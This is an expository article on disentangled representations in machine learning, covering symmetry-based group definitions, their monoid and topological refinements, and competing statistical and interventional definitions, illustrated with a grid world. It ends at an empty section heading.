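# Disentangled representations: definitions, and their value for generalisation and control

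## What disentangled representations are meant to do

A disentangled representation is an internal code that keeps the separate aspects of an observation, such as the position and the colour of an object, in separate parts. Such codes are a topic in representation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a model should recode raw input (mostly pixels) before it is used for a particular task. Researchers have pursued disentangled codes since the early 1990s. They hope that a system with such a code will learn from fewer examples, cope better with unfamiliar situations, and act more competently. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and part of the disagreement is about what "disentangled" means.

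### A world with one object

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea using a small grid world that contains one object. The object can step left, right, up or down, and if it steps off one edge it reappears at the opposite one. It can also change colour by stepping around a circle of hues. Nothing else changes, so the column x, the row y and the colour c describe the whole state of this world. Each of them is a factor of variation, an aspect of the world that can change while the others stay fixed.

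A camera records pixels rather than these three facts, and one step to the right changes many pixels at once. An encoder is a network that computes a shorter list of numbers from the picture. This list is the representation, or code, and each number in it is one dimension. For example, if columns, rows and hues all run from 0 to 9, one encoder might output (x, y, c) and another (x + y, y + c, x + c).

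| State of the world | Separated code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Column 2, row 3, colour 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (5, 4, 3) |
| The same, one step to the right | (3, 3, 1) | (6, 4, 4) |
| The same as the first, one colour step on | (2, 3, 2) | (5, 5, 4) |

The two codes hold exactly the same information but arrange it differently. For example, adding the first and third numbers of the mixed code, subtracting the second and halving the result gives the column. A step to the right changes two numbers in the mixed code but only one in the other, and a change in the mixed code's middle number could mean a new row or a new colour. Arrangement can matter a great deal. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) gives the example of decimal notation, which added no new information about quantities but let people solve far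 more problems with numbers.

Ordinary pictures don't come with labels for column and hue, so the encoder has to learn from the pictures alone. The usual method is to pair it with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the picture from the code. The pair is called an autoencoder, and training reduces its reconstruction error, the difference between the picture and the rebuilt copy. This puts useful information into the code but does little to separate column from hue, since a decoder can learn to decode the mixed code as well as the separated one.

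Many disentangling methods start from the variational autoencoder (VAE). Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson (2017) explain in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior* that its encoder outputs a distribution over codes, rather than the single code an ordinary encoder outputs, and that training penalises distributions far from one fixed in advance. That fixed distribution is often a set of independent bell curves, one per dimension. However, the plain VAE does not specify what any dimension should represent.

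### Keeping information or discarding it

For a long time, many computer vision researchers looked instead for invariant features, which stay the same when lighting or viewpoint changes. In the grid world, a code that contains only c is invariant to movement because it stays the same wherever the object goes. An equivariant code changes in a way that matches the change in the world. With (x, y, c), a step to the right always adds one to the first number, as long as the object stays clear of the edge.

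A code can be equivariant without being disentangled. The mixed code is equivariant, because a step to the right always adds one to its first and third numbers. A disentangled code is also equivariant as a whole, but each of its parts changes with only one factor and is invariant to the rest.

A representation made invariant for one task discards information that another task may need. Guillaume Desjardins, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio, in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012), note that a person's identity is irrelevant to recognising their expression, even though identity may well account for most of the variation in the pixels. For a system that recognises people, expression is the irrelevant factor. Once a representation has discarded either one, no later stage can restore it. A network with only one task can discard what that task doesn't need, but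 it is often hard to tell beforehand which factors will matter. Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in *Representation Learning* (2012), therefore recommend disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little as is practical.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) themselves state a limit to this argument in *InfoGAN*. A code with separate dimensions for hairstyle, eye colour and glasses doesn't help if the task is to tell whether the number of red pixels is odd or even. Anyone who builds a disentangled code is therefore making an assumption about the tasks it will be used for. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues defend this assumption by appeal to physics. They argue that people need to manipulate rocks and water, and hardly ever arbitrary regions of space, so a code that follows physical properties should suit the tasks people care about. The assumption seems reasonable for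 robots and photographs, but a code can be well disentangled and still be unsuited to its task.

### From factorial codes to β-VAE

The idea of disentangled representations predates the term. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, looked for codes whose dimensions are statistically independent, so that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. Barlow and colleagues had described such "factorial codes" in 1989 but had no efficient general method for finding them. Schmidhuber's method trains a predictor network for each code unit to predict its value from all the other units, while training the units to make these predictions fail. A unit can then be unpredictable only by responding to something in the input that the other units do not reveal.

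Schmidhuber expected such codes to speed up later supervised learning, help generalisation, and represent the positions of different objects with different symbols. He described his experiments as toy ones and suspected that the general problem might be computationally intractable. Independence is also a difficult target because it is a property of a data set, and the factors behind the data may not be independent. If red objects are mostly on the left in the training pictures, colour and horizontal position are correlated, so a code with independent dimensions cannot give each factor its own dimension.

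The current vocabulary comes from *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009). Bengio called the position, orientation and lighting of an object "factors of variation" because they can vary separately and often independently, and suggested that each layer of a deep network might disentangle them a little further. A 2012 review by Bengio and colleagues, published in a journal in 2013, made disentangling such factors a general goal for the field. This goal rests on the assumption that most of what a system learns about one factor holds across many settings of the others. Bengio and colleagues left open how to turn the goal into a training criterion, and even asked whether anything was necessary beyond fitting the data well with a good model.

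Most early methods relied on supervision, using either labels for the factors or pairs of images known to match in all but one factor. InfoGAN used neither. It builds on the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Chen and colleagues reserved a few of the random numbers as a code and trained a further network to recover the code from the image, so each code number had to visibly affect the image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a ten-valued code number came to determine which digit appeared. With each value matched to a digit, this number classified images with a 5% error rate. Two continuous code numbers came to control slant and width. In an ordinary adversarial network, varying the corresponding number produced no clearly interpretable change.

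Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, pursued the same goal with an autoencoder, adding one adjustable weight to the VAE's training objective. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that this weight restricts how much information the code can carry. Higgins and colleagues' 2018 paper on definitions reported that InfoGAN trained unstably and often missed factors, and that most newer methods had built on β-VAE. They belong to the group that invented β-VAE, so they are not neutral judges of InfoGAN.

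### Three requirements, and where researchers disagreed

People who called a code disentangled had up to three properties in mind. Modularity means that each part of the code carries information about at most one factor. Compactness means that each factor sits in only one part. Explicitness means that one can recover every factor from the code, in the strict version by a linear function, that is, a weighted sum of the dimensions plus a constant. (Some papers call the three disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.) The properties come apart quite easily, as a few codes for the grid world show if "part" means a single dimension:

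| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y, c) | yes | yes | yes |
| (x + y, y + c, x + c) | no | no | yes |
| (x, y, c, c) | yes | no | yes |
| (10x + y, c) | no | yes | no |
| (x², y, c) | yes | yes | no |

According to the 2018 survey of opinion by Higgins and colleagues, everyone accepted modularity, and researchers generally agreed that a code should capture all the factors. They disagreed about compactness. Most of the newer methods and measures were designed for one dimension per factor, while many earlier methods, and one measure from 2018, allowed several. Someone might want several for colour, because although a hue fits into one number, the familiar red, green and blue values take three, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with a code that used them. Strict explicitness was also contentious, since few methods trained for it but several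 measures gave lower scores to codes that lacked it.

There was a more basic disagreement about what counts as a factor. The answer seems easy for computer-generated images, where the factors are the settings of the program that drew them, but photographs come with no such list. Even in the grid world, position could count as one factor or two, and treating it as one may well suit a task better. Most people would say that rotation in three dimensions has three factors, one for each axis. But a quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another leaves an object facing differently from the same two turns in the opposite order, so it is not obvious that the three are separate in the way that position and colour are.

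Researchers also disagreed about whether a code has only one correct set of axes. A code could describe position by column and row, or by two diagonals, as in (x + y, x − y, c). The diagonal version fails if a disentangled code must use the axes that a person would pick, but any pair of axes works equally well if position is one factor with two dimensions. Because these questions were open, two research groups could reach opposite verdicts on the same code, and most work relied on human intuition to judge whether a code was disentangled.

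### The promised benefits

Bengio wrote in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) that if we could separate out the underlying factors, "we would have almost solved the learning problem". Such high expectations rest on several claims, which need separate tests.

One purpose of a disentangled code is to reduce the data a later task needs. The grid world with ten columns, ten rows and ten hues has 1,000 states but only 30 factor values. A classifier that treats each state separately may need examples of all 1,000. If the task depends only on colour and colour has its own dimension, the classifier can use that dimension alone and in principle needs little more than examples of the ten hues.

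The same reasoning suggests that a system could handle unseen combinations. If the training pictures show red objects only on the left and blue objects on both sides, a red object on the right is a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar position. Disentanglement is also meant to help a system transfer to new tasks or altered surroundings. When only the lighting changes, only the parts of the model that deal with lighting should need an update, and a system learning a new task can ignore the irrelevant parts of the representation.

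The last claim is that disentangled representations help with control. An agent in the grid world has to learn what its actions do, and this should be easier if "step right" changes one number in a regular way. In the 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues add that an agent could practise controlling one part of its code at a time, such as an object's position, and later reuse that skill to stack objects.

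Separation alone does not guarantee any of these benefits, because each also depends on the network that reads the code. A large network that receives (x, y, c) may well learn "red and on the left" as a single feature if that fits the training pictures. A network that receives the mixed code can also recover x, y and c with a few additions and subtractions, and may learn to do so with enough data. The benefits therefore have to be tested empirically, by holding the information in the code roughly constant, varying how well the code separates it, and measuring whether later learning improves.

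### The standard test images

Such tests need pictures whose factors the experimenter already knows. The most common set is dSprites, a collection of computer-generated white two-dimensional shapes. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists six factors, but colour is always white. The catalogue entry, *dSprites dataset* (Matthey et al., 2024), gives the five that vary: 3 shapes (square, ellipse and heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. An experimenter can therefore withhold any combination from training and test on it later. Including every combination once also makes the factors perfectly independent, which is rarely true of photographs.

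MPI3D, from 2019, is closer to real conditions. Its images show an object on the end of a robot arm, and seven factors vary: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and the arm's movement in two directions. The dataset comes as simple computer renderings, realistic renderings and photographs of a physical arm, so researchers can train a model on the renderings and check whether its representation still works on the photographs.

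## The definition through symmetry transformations

Most early disputes about disentangling arose because nobody had said precisely what a factor was. In 2018 Higgins and colleagues tried to fix this by starting with the changes a scene can undergo and asking which of its properties stay the same. The idea comes from physics, where Emmy Noether proved that every conservation law corresponds to a continuous symmetry (conservation of momentum, for instance, corresponds to symmetry under shifts in space). A symmetry transformation is a reversible change that alters some properties of the world and leaves others as they were. For example, moving an apple from a table into a bag changes where it is, but it is still an apple. Their paper gives a definition but no method for learning codes that meet it.

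### Groups, products and actions

A group is a set of transformations with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One transformation, usually written e, does nothing, and every transformation has an inverse that undoes it. Combining three transformations in order gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

In the grid world with four columns, the moves "right by 0, 1, 2 or 3" form a group, because the object reappears at the opposite edge when it moves off the grid. Moving right by 3 and then by 2 is the same as moving right by 1, and moving right by 1 undoes moving right by 3. A step left is the same as three steps right, so it isn't a separate element. This group is called the cyclic group C4, or C_N if there are N columns.

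Rows and hues also have cyclic groups. The direct product of the three groups, G = Gx × Gy × Gc, contains every triple of moves, one from each group, such as two steps right, one step up and three hues forward. Triples compose component by component. With four columns, four rows and four hues, G has 64 transformations.

In a direct product, moves from different components must commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, but moves within one component need not. The 2022 review by Higgins and colleagues illustrates this with three tables that each hold a cube and a pyramid. Swapping the first two cubes and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order, but it makes no difference whether the cubes or the pyramids are rearranged first. The whole group is therefore a direct product of two groups, although neither is commutative. The eight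 rotations and reflections of a square picture do not form a direct product of rotations and reflections. Each is a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with or without one fixed reflection, but turning the picture 90 degrees and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it and then turning it.

An action of an abstract group on a set specifies what each transformation g does to each member x of the set, and the result is written g·x. The identity e must leave every member unchanged, so e·x = x, and applying h and then g must give the same result as applying the chained transformation gh. One group can act on many different sets, and the definition of disentanglement uses this by having the same group act on both the world and the code.

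### From the world to the code

Let W be the set of world states, O the set of observations and Z the set of codes. A generative process b (the camera, in the grid world) turns a state into an observation, and an inference process h (the encoder) turns the observation into a code. Chaining the two gives a map f from W to Z. The group G already acts on W, and the aim is to find an action of G on Z such that

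g·f(w) = f(g·w) for every g in G and every w in W.

The right-hand side is the code of the state after the world changes, and the left-hand side is the code of the old state with the corresponding change applied to it. If the two are always equal, f is equivariant, and an agent can work out the effect of a step without observing the new state.

Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled with respect to a decomposition G = G1 × … × Gn if it meets three conditions:

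1. There is an action of G on Z.
2. The map f is equivariant between the action on W and the action on Z.
3. Z splits into parts Z1, …, Zn such that each part changes only under the subgroup with the same number, and all the other subgroups leave it fixed.

The first two conditions are easy to meet when every state has its own code. To apply g to a code, one can look up the state it stands for, transform that state and encode the result. The conditions can fail when f gives two states the same code. Suppose a screen hides part of the grid. A red object and a blue one look alike behind the screen and get the same code, but after a step to the right they come into view and get different codes. No rule based only on the code can produce both results. Higgins and colleagues reply that an agent able to move and look behind the screen can recover the missing information. Giving several states the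 same code does not always break equivariance. A code that stores only colour is equivariant because every step leaves it unchanged, so equivariance does not guarantee that a code is informative.

The third condition matters most. When Z is a vector space, the parts are subspaces, and they need not line up with single dimensions. In the mixed code (x + y, y + c, x + c), a step right always moves the code along the direction (1, 0, 1), a step up along (1, 1, 0) and a colour step along (0, 1, 1). These directions are independent and span the code space, so the mixed code is disentangled by this definition, even though it fails any test that requires one factor per dimension.

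The code (x, y, c + xy) does fail, because it cannot be split into separate subspaces. In row 0 a step right adds (1, 0, 0), and in row 1 it adds (1, 0, 1). A subspace for the column would have to contain both and therefore their difference, (0, 0, 1), which is the direction in which a colour step moves the code.

A stricter, linear version of the definition also requires each transformation to act on the code as a matrix, with the matrix for "h, then g" equal to the matrix for g times the matrix for h. If such a code is disentangled, then with suitable axes every matrix is block-diagonal, with one block for each part of the code and zeros elsewhere. "Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations" predicts that an agent would learn how its world behaves much more efficiently from a code like this.

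### The grid world worked through

For the grid world, Higgins and colleagues give a linear disentangled representation explicitly:

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

Each factor becomes a point on a circle in the complex plane. With N = 4 the points are a quarter turn apart, and e^(2πix/4) is simply i^x:

| Column | Complex number | The same as two real numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
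| 1 | i | (0, 1) |
| 2 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | −i | (0, −1) |

A step right multiplies the first number in the code by i and leaves the other two, which represent row and colour, unchanged. For example, an object in column 2 and row 3 with colour 1 has the code (−1, −i, i). If the object moves right to column 3, the encoder outputs (−i, −i, i). Multiplying the first number of the original code by i gives the same result, since i × (−1) = −i.

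The check also works at the edge of the grid, where a step right from the last column takes the object back to column 0. The first number in the code for column 0 is 1, and i × (−i) = 1. The check works for every state because i^(x+1) = i × i^x, and the same argument covers rows and colours.

Written with real numbers, the code has six dimensions, two per factor. A step right multiplies the first pair of coordinates by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. The full six-by-six matrix has this block in its top left corner, ones along the rest of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Applying it four times gives the identity, as four steps right bring the object back to its starting column.

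Higgins and colleagues also trained a model, CCI-VAE, on pictures of such a world, with shades of grey for the colours. CCI-VAE is a variant of β-VAE that gradually raises the amount of information the code may carry. It learned roughly (λx·x, λy·y, λc·c), where the λs are constants, so each factor had its own dimension and a step in that factor added a fixed amount to that dimension. Higgins and colleagues judged this an acceptable approximation from plots and from pictures decoded while they varied one dimension at a time. They did not use a numerical score.

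The learned code differs from the ideal one in two ways. First, it represents a step by adding a constant, which is not a linear operation, since a matrix always maps the zero vector to itself. Second, it loses the wrap-around. In the world, a step right from the last column leads to the first, but adding λx once more to the code goes past the end of the scale. One dimension is too few to represent this cycle, because a line, unlike a circle, has two ends. The 2022 review reports that models of this family often lose the cyclic aspect while keeping much of the rest, such as the fact that steps commute.

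### What the definition settles

The definition settles several of the old questions. A factor is now whatever one subgroup changes. The third condition requires modularity, but with subspaces in place of single dimensions. Compactness is not required, because a part may have as many dimensions as it needs, and the circle code needs two for each factor. A representation may therefore use three numbers for colour. It may also use diagonal axes for position, since the definition does not fix the axes within a part. Only the linear version of the definition requires that a later task be able to read off the factors with a linear function.

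The definition's result for rotation in three dimensions is less intuitive. The rotations about each axis form a subgroup, any two of these subgroups share only the rotation that does nothing, and together they generate every rotation. But rotations about different axes don't commute. If a pencil points east, a quarter turn about the vertical axis makes it point north, and a quarter turn about the east–west axis then makes it point up. In the opposite order, the turn about the east–west axis only spins the pencil on its own length, so it still points east, and the turn about the vertical axis then makes it point north.

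Suppose a code had a separate part for each axis. One turn would change only the first part and the other only the second, so making the turns in either order would produce the same code. An equivariant code would then have to give the same numbers to a pencil pointing up and a pencil pointing north, losing the information it was meant to store. By this definition, all three-dimensional rotations belong in a single part of the code. That part can still be separate from colour, because an object's colour does not affect how it turns.

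This seems to me the definition's most useful result, because we would probably have got it wrong by intuition alone. It also means that a low score for failing to separate the three axes may reflect a mistake in the test.

### Everything depends on the decomposition

Under this definition, a code is disentangled only with respect to a chosen decomposition of the group. For example, the code (10x + y, c) for the ten-by-ten grid is entangled with respect to Gx × Gy × Gc because column and row share one dimension, but it is disentangled if one treats all position changes as a single subgroup. Higgins and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because different tasks call for different levels of detail.

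Some groups also split in ways that nobody would want. With six columns, the moves along a row are a product of two smaller groups, namely moves by three columns and moves by two. A move by three switches between odd and even columns but leaves the remainder on division by three alone, and a move by two does the reverse. A code with one part for odd or even and another for the remainder is therefore disentangled with respect to this split, although it is hard to imagine a robot that would benefit. (The 2018 paper uses four columns as its example of such a split, but C4 does not split this way. In a product of two two-element groups every move undoes itself, and one step around four columns does not.)

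A more serious problem is a decomposition that mixes position with colour. With N = 4, consider the code (i^(x+c), i^y, i^c):

| Move | First part | Second part | Third part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | times i | same | same |
| Step up | same | times i | same |
| Colour step | times i | same | times i |
| Colour step together with a step left | same | same | times i |

A colour step changes two parts, so the code is entangled under the usual decomposition. But we could replace the subgroup of colour steps with the subgroup generated by the combined move in the last row. The new subgroups still commute and still generate all 64 transformations, and each changes exactly one part. Under this decomposition, the code is disentangled and the original circle code is entangled.

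The group alone does not determine which of the two decompositions to use. Higgins and colleagues call the split into position and colour the "natural" one and assume that the structure of the world determines it. They leave finding it to future work and assume a useful decomposition in the rest of the paper. They suggest that an agent could discover it by acting. Gravity, for example, makes vertical movement behave differently from horizontal movement, so an agent that lifts and drops things has a reason to separate the two.

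The old question of what counts as a factor therefore becomes the question of which subgroups are natural. This question is better because the mathematics rules out some answers, such as treating rotations about the three axes as separate factors. But people had hoped that a disentangling method would discover the factors of the world, and a definition that takes the decomposition as an input cannot be used to judge whether a method has discovered the right ones.

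### Steps that cannot be undone

A group contains only reversible transformations, but many of an agent's actions, such as eating food, cannot be reversed. Even walking into a wall is hard to describe with a group. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2025) identifies exactly which worlds the 2018 definition covers and extends it to others.

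Dean and colleagues describe a world as a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. Two sequences of actions count as the same if they lead to the same end state from every starting state. The distinct sequences form an algebra, which here means a set with a rule for chaining its elements. They prove that this algebra is a group acting on the world exactly when every action is possible in every state and each action can be undone by the same action from all states.

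The paper's running example is a grid with two columns and two rows that wraps around at the edges. Because the grid is so small, moving up has the same effect as moving down, and moving left has the same effect as moving right. That leaves four distinct transformations: do nothing, change row, change column, or change both. They form a group that splits into a row part and a column part.

Dean and colleagues then put a wall between the two cells of one row. A move into the wall leaves the agent where it is:

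| Start | Up or down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (walled row, left cell) | w2 | w1 | w0 |
| w1 (walled row, right cell) | w3 | w1 | w0 |
| w2 (open row, left cell) | w0 | w3 | w3 |
| w3 (open row, right cell) | w1 | w2 | w2 |

A step left from w0 wraps around the edge of the grid to w1. From w1, the wall blocks the same step, so the agent stays in w1. To return to its starting state, the agent must step right if it started in w0 and do nothing if it started in w1. No single action works in both cases, so "left" has no inverse and the algebra is no longer a group.

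One wall also makes the algebra much larger, with 26 distinct transformations instead of four. Two of them keep all four states apart, sixteen merge one pair of states, and eight merge two pairs. Order now matters as well. From w1, up and then left leads to w2, while left and then up leads to w3. (The paper's list of properties for this world calls the algebra commutative, but its own table of moves shows that it is not.)

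An algebra like this, which has a do-nothing element but may lack inverses, is called a monoid. The equivariance condition carries over to monoids because g·f(w) = f(g·w) does not require g to have an inverse. The definition of disentangling also carries over. The algebra must be a product of smaller algebras, and each part of the code may change under only one of them. Dean and colleagues derive both results with category theory, the general mathematics of structure-preserving maps. They also show that the equivariance condition then splits into one condition per part, so a system could in principle learn each part separately, even with a different algorithm for each.

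Under the generalised definition, the walled world still has equivariant codes, since any code that represents the four states differently is equivariant. But column and row no longer separate, because the effect of a step left on the column depends on the row. An agent in the right-hand column that steps left moves to the left-hand column if it is in the open row, but stays where it is if it is in the walled row.

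Extending the wall through both rows would restore the split. A step left would then always end in the right-hand column, and a step right in the left-hand one, whatever the row. The column part would have three transformations (nothing, left and right) and the row part two, making six in all. "Left" would still have no inverse, so the 2018 definition would not apply to this world, but the code (column, row) is disentangled under the generalised one. The generalised definition therefore covers more worlds, but it does not always allow separation when the effect of an action depends on the surroundings, as it very often does.

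The algebra also depends on whether the model allows the agent to attempt a blocked move. If it doesn't, the walled world has 59 distinct transformations rather than 26. In another of their worlds, where the agent can eat a single item, ruling out blocked actions lowers the number from 64 to 20. Dean and colleagues also extend equivariance to actions that are undefined in some states, which matters for what an agent can do with an object in a given state.

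Their paper is entirely formal and trains no model. It assumes a finite, fully observable world in which only the agent causes changes. They build on an earlier proof that an agent needs to see transitions between states to learn a symmetry-based representation. They do not establish when a representation can have separate parts for reversible and irreversible actions.

### Can a continuous encoder do it?

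In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) raised a different objection, about encoders rather than the worlds they represent. They argued that ordinary neural networks cannot put even simple transformations into a separate part of the code.

Their doubts began with experiments in which they trained a VAE, a β-VAE and a CCI-VAE on handwritten 4s in ten orientations. In each model, one dimension mostly controlled the rotation. When the training set included all ten digits, all three models failed to separate rotation from shape. Rotating a digit changed many dimensions at once, and a statistical search for a small rotation subspace not aligned with the individual dimensions also found none.

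The researchers next gave an autoencoder pairs of images along with the angle between them. They also fixed in advance how rotation should act on the code, turning the first two dimensions and leaving the rest unchanged. This extra help worked for some digits but not others. On 2,000 random shapes, the model often replaced the input with a different, stereotyped shape. The researchers could not rule out that a larger model with more training would succeed.

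They then proved more generally that if a finite group acts on the space of all images, no continuous encoder can give its transformations a subspace of their own. In a continuous encoder, as in most neural networks, a slight change to the image changes the code only slightly. Their example is an image with three pixels that shift in a circle. One part of the code must store all the information about the shift and nothing else, and another must store everything else about the image. The image (1, 0, 0) has three different shifted versions, so the first part needs three different values. But the blank image (0, 0, 0) is the same after every shift, so it can't have three different codes.

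Leaving out the blank image would not be enough. If the first part stores only the shift, it has just three possible values. But one can fade almost any image gradually into any other without passing through a blank one, and a continuous encoder cannot jump between separate values during the fade. The first part would therefore have the same value for every image and store nothing about the shift.

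In practice, the problem is worst near symmetric images. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. If one corner has a tiny bump, the turned image is still almost identical to the original, but the code for its orientation has to be quite different, so the encoder's output must change abruptly. Squares and ellipses, two of the three shapes in dSprites, have the same problem at 90 and 180 degrees respectively.

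This is a weaker objection to the 2018 definition than the theorem's wording suggests, because the theorem requires the first part to store only the shift, which goes beyond the three conditions. For three pixels with values p, q and r, let ω = e^(2πi/3) and take the code (p + q + r, p + qω + rω²). Moving every pixel one place along leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by ω. The code is continuous, even linear, and loses no information. It sends the blank image to (0, 0), which shifts leave unchanged, as they should. It meets all three conditions for the group of shifts. The theorem excludes it because the second number stores more than the shift. That number's size depends on the image's contrast, and its angle depends on what the image shows. The angle is 0 degrees for (1, 0, 0) and 60 degrees for (1, 1, 0), a difference no shift can produce, because shifts change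 the angle only in steps of 120 degrees.

That escape works as long as contrast does not need its own part of the code. Doubling every pixel value doubles both numbers, so the code is entangled if contrast is a second factor. One could store only the angle of the second number as the position, but that angle changes abruptly near any uniform image, where the second number is zero. The objection therefore applies when shape or contrast is itself a factor and the data include symmetric or near-symmetric images, both of which are common among real pictures. It may not apply to a data set with a few clearly asymmetric shapes.

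One response is to change the shape of the code space. *Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement* (Ravelonanosy, Menkovski and Portegies) uses a code that lies on a sphere and tests for disentanglement with the encoder's topological degree, which is roughly the number of times the data wrap around that sphere.

Bouchacourt and colleagues prefer to give up separate parts altogether. In their alternative definition, each subgroup has its own operator, which may change the entire code, and the encoder only has to be equivariant. The subgroups need not commute, so rotations can combine with shifts. (They add that the 2018 definition handles only commutative subgroups, but the example of the cubes and pyramids shows that this is wrong. Different subgroups have to commute with each other, and each may be non-commutative inside.)

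They built this idea into a model with a "shift operator". The model divides the code into blocks, each with as many numbers as the transformation has steps in a full cycle. To rotate an image by k steps, it shifts the numbers in every block by k places, wrapping around at the end. Representation theory guarantees that a suitable linear encoder exists for cyclic transformations that leave no pixel in place.

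The trained model learned to rotate the simple shapes, while the same linear autoencoder failed when rotation could act on only two dimensions. A version trained on pairs of images without the angle between them did nearly as well, with a mean squared error of about 0.001 on test shapes whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Stacked operators handled combinations of shifts and rotations. These were toy problems. The method needs pairs of transformed images and covers only finite cycles, and the researchers did not know how to adapt it to several objects in one picture or to objects that turn in depth.

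The alternative avoids the topological problem, but it gives up much of what people wanted from disentanglement. Under it, the raw image is already a disentangled representation of pixel shifts, because a shift acts on the list of pixels by a fixed rule. Bouchacourt and colleagues mention that one could learn such operators directly on images, but argue that an encoder is still useful for rearranging information or removing what a task does not need. An agent with these operators can predict what a step will do, but no part of its code represents colour separately from position. The hope of learning from fewer examples rested largely on that separation.

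## Competing definitions and the scores built on them

When Higgins and colleagues published the symmetry definition in December 2018, researchers had already proposed several other definitions and begun to build numerical scores on them. Some of these definitions start from a list of factors, others only from the statistics of the code. The same simple code often counts as disentangled under one definition but not under another, and its scores often differ too. A claim that one model is "more disentangled" than another therefore means little unless it states which definition it uses.

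### Statistically independent dimensions

The oldest definition goes back to Schmidhuber's factorial codes and requires the dimensions of the code to be statistically independent:

q(z) = q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(zₙ)

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. If the equation holds, knowing some dimensions never helps to predict another. The total correlation measures how far a code falls short of this:

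TC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(zₙ) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if the two are the same.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used total correlation to explain why β-VAE works. They showed that the penalty in its training objective is the sum of three terms: the information the code carries about individual images, the total correlation, and a term that keeps each dimension close to its prescribed bell curve. β-VAE puts extra weight on all three, so it also penalises useful information. Their model, β-TCVAE, puts extra weight only on the total correlation. Total correlation depends only on the codes, so a training method can penalise it without labels, which is the main attraction of the independence definition.

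Defining disentanglement as independence between a code's dimensions has a weakness, because the definition does not mention the factors the code should represent. A code whose dimensions never change meets the definition but carries no information about the factors. And if two factors follow independent bell curves of equal width, rotating the code by any angle leaves its dimensions independent, even when each dimension now mixes both factors, because the joint distribution looks the same from every direction. Chen and colleagues themselves call independence only a good starting point.

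### One factor per part

The second family of definitions uses modularity, compactness and explicitness. Eastwood and Williams proposed these properties in 2018, as did Ridgeway and Mozer, independently, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (2018). Eastwood and Williams included compactness in their definition, but Ridgeway and Mozer argued that only modularity and explicitness should define a disentangled code.

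One of their reasons is that a single number cannot represent a cycle, as with the grid's columns. A compact code for an object's orientation puts 1 degree and 359 degrees far apart, whereas the pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps them close together. Their other reason is that if only a minimal code counts as a solution, a network has few solutions to find and may get stuck during training, whereas a code with spare dimensions can be right in many equivalent ways. Chen and colleagues took the opposite view, that a truly disentangled model has only one dimension related to each factor.

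### Definitions based on interventions

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, call the process that generates the data disentangled if no factor causes another, although several factors may share a cause. In their example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in some colours, so the shape and colour of the printed objects are correlated, but repainting an object would not change its shape.

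A robot that has to grasp such objects needs features for shape and position, and these should not shift when the colour changes. To measure this, Suter and colleagues write do(G ← g) for setting factor G to the value g from outside. Let Z be a part of the code meant to capture the factors G_I, and let G_J be factors it should ignore. The post-interventional disagreement is

PIDA = d( E[Z | do(G_I ← g_I)], E[Z | do(G_I ← g_I, G_J ← g_J)] )

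where E is an average and d a distance. Suppose the grid has rows 0 to 9, all equally common, and someone sets the column to 2. A dimension that stores x averages 2, and still averages 2 if that person also sets the row to 9, so the disagreement is 0. A dimension that stores x + y averages 6.5 at first and 11 after the second intervention, a disagreement of 4.5.

Suter and colleagues built their interventional robustness score on such comparisons. Since no factor causes another, one can calculate the averages from ordinary labelled data without carrying out the interventions. The calculation weights each setting of the other factors by how common it is overall, rather than alongside the chosen value. This requires the relevant combinations to occur in the data, which is a problem if the printer never makes a certain shape in red.

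*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu et al., 2019) applies a similar idea to the generator, the network that turns a code into a picture. It splits disentanglement into two requirements. A part of the code is consistent with a factor if holding that part fixed keeps the factor fixed, however the other parts change. The part is restrictive if changing it changes only that factor.

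Two small generators show that neither consistency nor restrictiveness implies the other. The first draws an object in column z₁ with colour z₁ + z₂. Here z₁ is consistent with the column but not restrictive, because changing it also recolours the object. The second uses column z₁ + z₂ and colour z₂. Here z₁ is restrictive, because changing it only moves the object, but it is not consistent, because changing z₂ moves the object too. Neither requirement needs the factors to be independent. Shu and colleagues separated the two because different kinds of partial labelling can ensure one without the other.

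### What the definitions have in common

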